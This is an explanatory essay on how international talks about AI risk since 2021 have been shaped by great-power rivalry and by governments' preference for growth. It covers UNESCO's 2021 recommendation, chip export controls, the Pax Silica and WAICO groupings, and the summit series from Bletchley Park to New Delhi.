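# Politics and caution in international talks on AI risk since 2021

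## What is meant by politicised and cautious talks, and where they stood in 2021

Since 2021, governments, international organisations and scientists have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence in a growing number of forums: United Nations bodies, economic clubs, special summits, and private meetings where experts do not represent their governments. Relations among the United States, China and Russia have worsened over the same period. The talks cover discrimination by algorithms, weapons that select their own targets, help for poorer countries, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

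Observers disagree about how rivalry between the United States and China has affected international talks on AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, judges that it has brought discussion of global AI governance to a standstill. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, examines 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies) and finds approaches that complement one another. The two judgements are less opposed than they look, because Chatham House was looking for enforceable agreements, while the paper compared what organisations had written. An organisation can publish a great deal while its members agree on nothing binding. Whether the talks have become more political or more cautious therefore depends heavily on how one defines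 those words.

### Politicisation and securitisation

Political scientists use "politicisation" fairly neutrally. Zürn (2019), in *Politicization compared*, finds that scholarly definitions share a common core, "moving something into the realm of public choice". For him, an issue is more politicised the more people care about it, the more actors join the debate and the further apart their positions are. He notes that researchers who study international institutions often welcome politicisation as a sign that people have begun to take an interest.

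Diplomats tend to use "politicisation" more narrowly, and as a complaint. According to the CIA's *Politicization of International Technical Organizations* (1975), it had by then become the standard American term for the whole range of difficulties the United States faced in international institutions, where a coalition of small states was making American interests harder to maintain. Officials worried in particular that these difficulties had spread from the UN General Assembly to the technical agencies. The diplomatic sense is the one that matters for AI, so politicisation here means that a question treated as technical or shared becomes a contest between states over power, status or advantage.

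UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is a clear example. When the Reagan administration gave notice that the United States would leave at the end of 1984, Gregory Newell, an assistant secretary of state, complained that the agency "has extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with". Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* reported that he also accused it of hostility to free markets and a free press. The administration thought a body for schools and science had become a place where states fought over economic systems. Newell was speaking for one side of that dispute, and a side that is outvoted has every reason to call the vote political.

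The CIA analysts also found only minor damage to the work of the technical agencies, despite a high level of political rhetoric. Developing countries might need to make a political speech on a particular occasion, but they often expected to benefit from the agency concerned, or lacked the interest or expertise to disrupt it. This was an American assessment of whether bodies useful to America still worked, so it is hardly impartial, but it does give a reason to look at the work done in AI talks as well as the speeches.

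The term "securitisation" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars that includes Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that an issue may lie outside politics, governments may handle it through ordinary rules and open debate, or someone may frame it as an urgent threat to survival and so lift it out of ordinary politics. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* adds that this framing succeeds only if an audience accepts it and supports extraordinary measures. In talks on AI, securitisation means treating a subject as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and exceptional measures.

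Trade in computer chips can be politicised or securitised. A dispute over a chip tariff is ordinary trade politics, but a government can ban the sale outright if it persuades its legislators and allies that a rival's access to the chip endangers the nation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe American export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad) on semiconductors as a measure to hinder China's development of AI. In diplomacy, states argue loudly over a politicised subject but may stop discussing a securitised one with rivals.

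### Four ways of being cautious

Caution in talks means guardedness, and it takes four forms. Negotiators can avoid a subject. They can soften the wording, so that "must not" becomes "should not, as a rule". They can keep the wording strong but promise less, with no deadline, inspection or penalty. They can also restrict who takes part.

These forms do not increase or decrease together, and one often replaces another. A small group of allies may speak bluntly because their rivals are absent. A meeting of every state cannot exclude anyone, so its members usually accept softer wording or weaker promises. Calling the talks "more cautious" is therefore vague unless the writer says in which respect.

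All four differ from alarm about the technology, which can rise while the talks grow more guarded. The simplest reason is that a government loses little by signing a statement about grave danger but may lose a good deal by admitting an inspector. Even a government that thinks AI is dangerous can have reasons to refuse inspections or a treaty. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses.

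Alarm can also directly make officials more guarded. If they believe that very powerful AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, part of their fear will be that a rival gets it first, and they will warn of the danger while keeping what they know to themselves. But Chatham House also suggests that durable governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. If so, enough alarm would make officials less guarded. Since alarm can either increase or reduce caution, the two should be measured separately.

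### The kinds of forum and what each can decide

Here, a forum is any standing body or recurring meeting that hosts international talks on AI risk. Forums differ in who attends and how widely their decisions apply.

| Kind of forum | Who takes part | What the participants can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Universal UN bodies, such as the General Assembly and UNESCO | All member states | Resolutions and recommendations that states apply voluntarily; treaties, which bind the states that ratify them |
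| Clubs, such as the OECD, the G7 and the G20 | A limited membership | Shared principles and codes of conduct, which each member carries out at home if it chooses |
| Summits, such as the series on AI that began in 2023 | Governments that the host invites, often with companies and researchers | Joint declarations and voluntary pledges |
| Official talks between two governments (a form of Track I) | Diplomats and officials of both sides | Anything that both accept, from a further meeting to a treaty |
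| Unofficial talks (Track II) | Experts who do not speak for their governments | Nothing binding; proposals that they can take home to officials |

The main trade-off is between how many countries take part and how deeply they cooperate. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded economic and security allies, and only narrow common ground in bodies with a wider membership. Consensus rules also make agreement harder. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. According to Chatham House, the UN's preference for consensus pulls outcomes towards the lowest common denominator.

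Talks among like-minded countries have limits too. Roberts and colleagues report that even the members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, disagreed over what kind of international instrument to develop and settled for high-level measures, which had limited success. Such groups also sometimes need the agreement of rivals they leave out. Kerry and colleagues think broad consensus on limits to the military use of AI is impossible until the United States and China agree.

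Voluntary texts sometimes become compulsory later. Companies are free to ignore the technical standards that international standards bodies publish, but legislators can write those standards into law. Roberts and colleagues point out that some also become compulsory in practice because the whole industry follows them.

### What states had agreed by 2021

By the end of 2021, international agreements on AI outside the weapons field consisted mostly of principles. OECD members adopted a set in 2019, and the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, then committed to principles drawn from it. Roberts and colleagues think these rivals agreed easily because the principles were vague enough to suit very different governments. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example, but in their account the European Union took fairness to mean banning facial recognition,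 while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability.

In 2020, 15 founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, a narrower undertaking, to support the ethical adoption of the technology. Neither China nor Russia was among them. Writing four years after the launch, Roberts and colleagues saw little progress towards agreement on meaningful measures, which suggests that a smaller and friendlier membership was not enough to produce firm commitments.

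UNESCO reached the broadest agreement. Its General Conference commissioned a global text in November 2019, and on 23 November 2021 all 193 member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). They were to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or whatever other steps their constitutions allowed.

UNESCO's requests to governments were quite specific for a document of this kind. It asked them to make sure that responsibility for an AI system always rests with a person or an existing legal entity, to set up oversight, impact assessments, audits and protection for whistle-blowers, and to adopt data-protection rules with judicial backing. It also gave the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced, so that the benefits would spread. According to Computer Weekly's *Unesco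 member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, AI systems were never to receive legal personality, and UNESCO would ask members to report regularly on their progress.

Its strongest provisions concern surveillance and life-and-death decisions. UNESCO says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour. A human should make the final determination where a decision is irreversible or may involve life and death, and "as a rule" people should not cede such decisions to AI systems.

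This was a recommendation, although some newspapers called it a ban, and the difference explains much about which states could accept it. Inter Press Service noted in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that some of the adopting states were known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, condemned such systems as invasive but named no country or company. Of the four forms of caution, the states did not avoid a subject that embarrassed some of them or exclude many countries, but they were cautious in what they promised. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the adopting states had since worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and the others faced no consequences.

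The United States was not one of the 193. It had announced its withdrawal from UNESCO in October 2017, and the State Department cited mounting arrears, the need for reform, and what it called continuing anti-Israel bias (Blanchfield, 2017, *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*). So the country with the leading AI companies had no vote on the broadest agreement about AI ethics, for reasons unrelated to AI.

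### Is 2021 a sensible starting point?

There is a decent case for starting in 2021, just before most governments began to pay attention to the talks. In November of that year, nearly every state except the United States agreed on one text. A year later OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and Kerry and colleagues describe the many initiatives that followed in national governments, international organisations and ad hoc coalitions.

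Turobov and colleagues place a boundary at the same point. They divide the documents into periods of technological optimism (2016 to 2018), growing attention to AI's complications (2019 to 2021) and more developed frameworks (2022 to early 2024). This is modest support, because they sorted the themes with the help of ChatGPT, just over half of the documents came from the OECD and under a tenth from the UN, and dividing a gradual change into periods creates a boundary wherever the analyst chooses to put one.

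The greater difficulty is that the subject itself changed. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, was hardly on the diplomatic agenda in 2021. UNESCO's Recommendation opens with ethical issues that include bias, privacy, employment, disinformation, the environment, policing and "dual use", the use of one technology for both civilian and military ends. The closest that opening comes to loss of control is a remark that AI might in the long term challenge people's special sense of their own agency. This should not be counted as avoidance, which requires negotiators to know of a subject and decide to leave it out. In 2021 few of them had any reason to raise this one. For the same reason, a later declaration that mentions catastrophic risk does not by itself show that states have become more candid.

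AI was already a subject of international politics by 2021. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had been running since 2014. Roberts and colleagues trace the "arms race" framing of AI back at least to February 2020, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in an American newspaper that Silicon Valley could lose to China. In 2021, the European Union and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council to coordinate their policies, including those on AI.

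After 2021, AI became one of the United States' stated reasons for belonging to UNESCO. It had not been among the stated reasons for leaving in 2017. Biden administration officials justified returning by saying that China was filling the gap left by the United States, notably in setting standards for AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US rejoins the UNESCO. What's China got to do with it?* The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told senators that UNESCO was working on norms for AI and that "we want to be there". Ten members, including Russia and China, voted against readmission, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The United States returned in July 2023, PBS reported, and two years later announced that it would leave again. That departure takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025).

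## The view that great-power rivalry made the talks guarded

The United States rejoined UNESCO partly to stop China from setting standards for AI, and many observers see the same motive throughout AI diplomacy. In their view, officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow came to regard AI as a source of national power and now treat talks about its dangers as part of their rivalry. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that governments increasingly view advanced models, chips and computing power as instruments of national power. He says AI has become "strategic infrastructure", and he fears that national strategies are closing off global governance just as the need for it grows.

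### How rivalry would make negotiators guarded

On this view, the talks became guarded because governments changed how they classify AI. Officials can discuss an ordinary industrial product with almost anyone, but once they see it as a source of military and economic strength, they ask which country would gain from each proposal. Yilun Zhang gives the example of distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, in *Trade ‘n Tech Dispatch*, the newsletter of ICAS, a Washington institute that studies US-China relations. Developers in America and elsewhere have long used the technique. It is legal, although doing it without permission breaks the companies' terms of service. In April 2026 the White House warned that Chinese firms were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Zhang thinks the practice hasn't changed and that governments have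 begun to treat a commercial complaint as a strategic one. He may underrate the scale, which the White House says is new.

Security officials then gain a say in what a delegation may offer, but the public evidence for this step is thin. The shift is clear enough within the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release. President Trump gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency, and left the national standards institute a consultative role. But when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a month later, the American speaker came from the White House science office and talked about adoption and economic growth. Security agencies may have cleared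 her remarks, but that is a guess.

A concession on safety then starts to look like a loss of advantage. If the United States and China each agreed to hold back their strongest models for six months of testing, neither would lose ground as long as both complied, but if one cheated, the other would have given away half a year. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its capabilities can't be measured precisely, so each side would struggle to check on the other. A government that fears falling behind more than it fears an accident will refuse the deal. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, openly ranked the risks this way in June 2026 when he said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us".

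Even describing a danger can put a country at a disadvantage, because an official who explains convincingly how a model could attack a computer network also reveals roughly what the model can do. A rival may react by seeking the same capability. ICAS reports that the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 announced a domestic alternative to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and presented Mythos as a capability that China could not do without.

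Finally, the people who chair the talks drop contested subjects so that nobody walks out. Komaitis describes a temptation to avoid discussing security, which immediately exposes competing national interests. He thinks avoiding it would make the UN's dialogue largely irrelevant, because governments would hold the important conversations elsewhere. But he also warns against letting security take over: "Once every governance question becomes a national security question, cooperation inevitably narrows". Transparency and joint technical work would suffer too, and governance could shrink to bargaining between blocs.

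The Geneva meeting, held a week after his essay appeared, only partly supports his view. Its organisers chose four themes: the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight. Neither military AI nor the supply of chips had its own theme, yet António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the session with a renewed call for controls on autonomous weapons. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The agenda is consistent with governments avoiding the subject of safety, but also with most of the UN's 193 members wanting help more than limits.

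### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Those who blame rivalry can point to Russia's exclusion from several organisations after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March the OECD suspended Russia and Belarus from its bodies, and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human-rights organisation, expelled Russia. The Council's remaining members and several outside countries then negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI without Russia, and it opened for signature in 2024.

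Scientific institutions also cut ties with Russia. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university near Moscow, the day after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024. Neither institution exists to discuss AI risk, but scientists who work together come to know and trust one another, and governments have few other ways to build that trust between hostile countries.

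These measures were cautious about who took part, but they do not show that the remaining members spoke less freely or promised less. The Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty after Russia had left, so by that measure its members became less cautious. The war also did not end agreement in every forum where Russia kept its seat. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists G20 declarations from 2023 and 2024 that included passages on AI, though in general terms. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia can block a decision, are a separate matter.

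Russia also found other forums for talks. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* describes Russia promoting its approach through the UN dialogue, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and meetings with the South-East Asian states. A specialist from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations contributed to the paper by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, alongside British and German academics. The invasion seems to have divided the civilian talks on AI more than it stopped them.

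### Export controls and disputes over models

China's chief complaint is about American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed just below them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into tiers of access, and the Trump administration scrapped it within months. Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell some previously restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

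Chinese negotiators may reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit dangerous AI is another way to limit Chinese AI, since the US government already does so whether or not that AI is dangerous. The revenue-sharing deal adds to this suspicion, because it is hard to believe that a chip endangers national security if the government will accept a fee to allow its export. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets this as a clear rebuke of American policy.

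Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the complaint at greater length in a paper they led for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, with a writing group drawn entirely from Chinese institutions. They accuse "some countries", which they do not name, of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". They argue that such measures have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. In their view, the zero-sum thinking behind these measures leaves less room for cooperation and makes countries less able and less willing to take part in governance. They add that decoupling, the deliberate separation of economies and supply chains, has further damaged the world's capacity to respond to AI risks together.

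The paper claims this effect on the talks but gives little evidence for it. The two studies it cites in this passage, from RAND and Brookings, are about the spread of AI and American technological leadership, not negotiations. Before geopolitics, the paper lists three other obstacles to a global framework: the unpredictability of the technology, the unequal development of countries, and the lack of clear responsibility among the many organisations involved. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, even though the first chip controls had given it a reason for distrust a year earlier.

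In 2026 the disputes spread from chips to AI models. In mid-June Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of the largest distillation attack it had detected. Anthropic had also experimented with ways to identify when users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, were in China. Alibaba told its employees to switch from Claude Code to its own product, and China's industry ministry said Claude Code contained a security vulnerability. According to ICAS, Washington widened its import bans on Chinese telecommunications and surveillance equipment in the same month. After the Pentagon blacklisted several Chinese technology companies, Beijing placed export controls on ten American defence firms and excluded 46 American companies from government procurement.

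The American government then suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, until 30 June, citing fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. ICAS notes that America's partners lost access without consultation or notice. The suspension fits the first step of the mechanism well, since officials plainly treated a commercial model as a strategic asset, but it is harder to explain by rivalry alone because it also cut off allies such as Britain and Japan.

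Rivalry does not determine everything the two governments do, and both still hold back when they want to. For example, the Commerce Department has delayed publishing a security blacklist of more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI company DeepSeek, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing further.

### Pax Silica

By mid-2026 the United States and China were each recruiting countries to a group of its own. The State Department launched the American group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founders, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 participants had signed its non-binding declaration, including India, the United Arab Emirates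 and the European Union.

In December 2025 the State Department said that the Pax Silica partnership was "not about isolating others", The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported. But the founders also pledged to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said he wanted something more agile than the G7 or the G20, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported. In June he told a summit in Washington that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Thirty-five countries signed a statement there on the opportunities of AI.

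Security became more prominent in November 2026, when ten of the participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They affirmed that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and undertook to guard technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, also provides for working groups on supply chains, regulation, the use of AI and security. The signatories worried about theft, misuse, disruption and hostile control of infrastructure, but did not mention loss of control of the AI systems themselves. Even these friendly governments softened their wording in one place. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

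Ten countries signed, compared with 25 for the original declaration. They were all seven founding countries plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The event was a retreat for founders, so the smaller number may reflect who was invited rather than reluctance to accept firmer language.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there as an intergovernmental body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, and Guterres attended the ceremony. No G7 or EU country had joined by October, according to The Business Times. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify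 the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

The members promise to uphold the UN Charter, cooperate for "shared benefit" and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They plan to exchange technology and experience, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education, with the UN as the central platform. This suits countries that want access to AI and see little need for another set of restrictions.

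WAICO is open to countries on the other side. China invited the European Union, which already belonged to Pax Silica, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. In November China's ambassador in Washington also invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risks little by inviting a country that will almost certainly decline, and the invitation makes Pax Silica look exclusive. The two groups' memberships do overlap, since Kazakhstan has signed up to both.

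At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat condemned restrictions on technology and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 pupils at a school. Another Iranian official proposed a department for AI ethics and said some members welcomed the idea. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports both statements. Half a century ago, CIA analysts described much the same mixture of politics and technical work in the UN's technical agencies.

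Experts who discussed both groupings at a Brookings dialogue on 23 July 2026 were unimpressed. Their remarks are anonymous, and Tanner and colleagues do not say how many people held each opinion. Several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. The State Department had announced three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama. Many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the suspension of Fable 5.

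Speakers said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and suggested that China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download. They also said it had few African participants, although Togo and Sudan signed eight days later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Several participants feared that the two groupings together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs.

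That fear is reasonable, but both groupings are too recent to have caused much of the guardedness in the wider talks. UNESCO's members chose a voluntary text in 2021, before the invasion, the chip controls or either grouping, and the G20's principles of 2019 were even vaguer. Rivalry may explain why governments have not moved on to firmer promises, but it cannot explain why their first ones were weak.

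### Is there really a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-led the World Internet Conference paper, raises a more basic objection. He argues that the "race" between the United States and China is largely a story told by actors associated with the United States. If so, some of the people who complain of the rivalry have helped to create it, and it is not simply a condition that negotiators have to live with. A company facing regulation at home can oppose it by arguing that it would let China win.

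Rendall and colleagues give American examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Participants in the Brookings dialogue likewise said Chinese policy concentrated on spreading AI through the domestic economy, as the government had done with earlier information technologies.

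This is decent evidence of what Chinese leaders say and fund in public, but it cannot establish what they intend. To appeal to WAICO's members, China needs to look like a partner rather than a competitor, so its officials have good reason to avoid talk of a race. Chinese companies are less restrained. The Brookings participants thought these companies spoke about general intelligence and superintelligence much as American firms do. According to ICAS, Chinese regulators are also understood to be considering limits on foreign access to the country's advanced models, partly to protect China's competitive position.

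The objection is also limited to the idea of a race to build superintelligence. The explanation of guarded talks requires only that officials believe AI matters to national power and that the other side is trying to get ahead in it. Chinese diplomats can resent the American chip controls even if China is not pursuing superintelligence, whatever persuaded Americans to adopt them.

States can act on the belief that they are in an AI race whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. They worry about a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another into responding, and the response seems to confirm the original fear. The same could happen in talks. An American official who believes in the race might withhold information and support export controls.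 Chinese officials might then conclude that the United States means to hold their country back, and become guarded in turn.

It still matters whether the story came first, because people can stop telling a story more easily than they can change the distribution of power. Komaitis regards strategic competition as a structural shift that diplomats cannot reverse, and asks only that they keep talking despite it, as Reagan and Gorbachev did in Geneva in 1985. Rendall and colleagues think the United States can still avoid provoking a full race by cooperating and by adopting its own safety measures. In September 2026, while both groupings were still recruiting, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI.

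## The view that governments chose growth over safety for their own reasons

Governments can also lose interest in AI safety for reasons that have little to do with China. Most of them want investment, data centres and an AI company of their own that can compete abroad, and many ministers believe that strict rules would drive these away. On this view, the talks would have become less cautious even if Washington and Beijing had been on good terms.

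Kraus (2025) gives the fullest account of the change in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an essay on the American website Lawfare. He thinks democracies moved from discussing AI's risks to promoting its benefits, and he blames the Trump administration above all, followed by geopolitical competition, pressure from companies and AI's growing commercial success. Competition with China is not a domestic cause, so his evidence for it has to be separated from his evidence for the domestic explanation. Much of his evidence comes from a series of international summits that began in 2023, and each host government largely chose its summit's agenda.

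### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Britain wanted participants to consider the risks of AI, especially from the most advanced models, and to discuss coordinated action against those risks. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

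China took no part in a narrower agreement the next day. The United States, nine of its allies and partners, and the EU met ten AI companies and backed cooperation on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain and the United States also set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and advise on policy but cannot regulate. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, calls these institutes the most significant result of Bletchley.

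South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Torchio describes its purpose as reaffirming the commitment to safety while adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ministers promised to work out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards.

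China attended but did not sign, although two Chinese companies joined others in making voluntary safety commitments. Rivalry may well explain China's decision, but it does not explain a softening of the talks, because the governments that signed were still taking on new safety work.

### Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron broadened the programme to cover the public interest, work, culture, trust and global governance. He also wanted investment, and the day before the opening he announced €109 billion of private money for AI infrastructure in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. Macron called it "a time for innovation and acceleration", according to *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025).

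Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the AI race is largely an American story, attended the Paris AI summit and wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. The sessions where companies were due to present their safety frameworks, and researchers their findings on new security threats, took place in hotels around Paris that the participating organisations had booked in a hurry. The organisers gave a back room to discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Torchio found no substantial commitment to safety in the summit's final statement.

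Both writers wanted the summit to continue the work of Bletchley, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admits he misjudged how quickly political priorities were changing. Their disappointment probably affected their accounts. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also reports that there was little discussion of harms AI was already causing, which counts against the view that France merely replaced speculative dangers with pressing ones.

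By Torchio's count, sixty countries and organisations signed the final statement, including China. The United States and Britain refused. American officials had objected to references to existential risk, environmental damage and a role for the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh says many observers blamed the refusal on the language about diversity and inclusion, which the Trump administration opposes. The draft leaked before the summit barely mentioned extreme risks, so the other objections, none of which concerned China, probably mattered more.

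Vice-President JD Vance presented the American position in person. He told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked countries that wanted regulation he considered burdensome.

Britain gave a different reason. The government said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson also said signing was not in the country's interest. If the British explanation was sincere, ministers rejected the statement partly because it was too weak, although observers often mention the two refusals together. The explanation may instead have been a polite way of siding with Washington, though neither commentary offers evidence of that.

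### New Delhi and Geneva

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It wanted to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China and to spread the benefits of AI more widely, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). These aims took a position on the rivalry between the two powers, but they were also ordinary ambitions for a large developing country. Investors again announced large sums, totaling $200 billion according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

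The New Delhi Declaration appeared a day late, with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later gave a total of 91 endorsers. Both the United States and China endorsed it. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the signatories called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments, and the initiatives they highlighted, such as pooling research capacity, were voluntary.

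In Paris, the Trump administration refused to sign a statement that China signed, but a year later it endorsed another that China also signed. China's signature therefore cannot have been the obstacle in Paris. The administration seems to have cared more about what the statements might be used to justify, particularly regulation of American companies.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, Swissinfo reported. ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) reports that Swiss officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. Swiss President Guy Parmelin wants to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules. He urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's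 *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Switzerland houses many international organisations and has no frontier AI company to protect, so this agenda suits its interests, just as investment suited France's.

### New names for the safety institutes

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the renaming would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", but that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using the company's technology in public services.

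In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that in 2023 the government had promised to study bias and misinformation, so the new remit was narrower.

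Fuelle and Lang go further in their essay for the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, and say that Britain also turned away from existential risk. The letter does not support this. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this.

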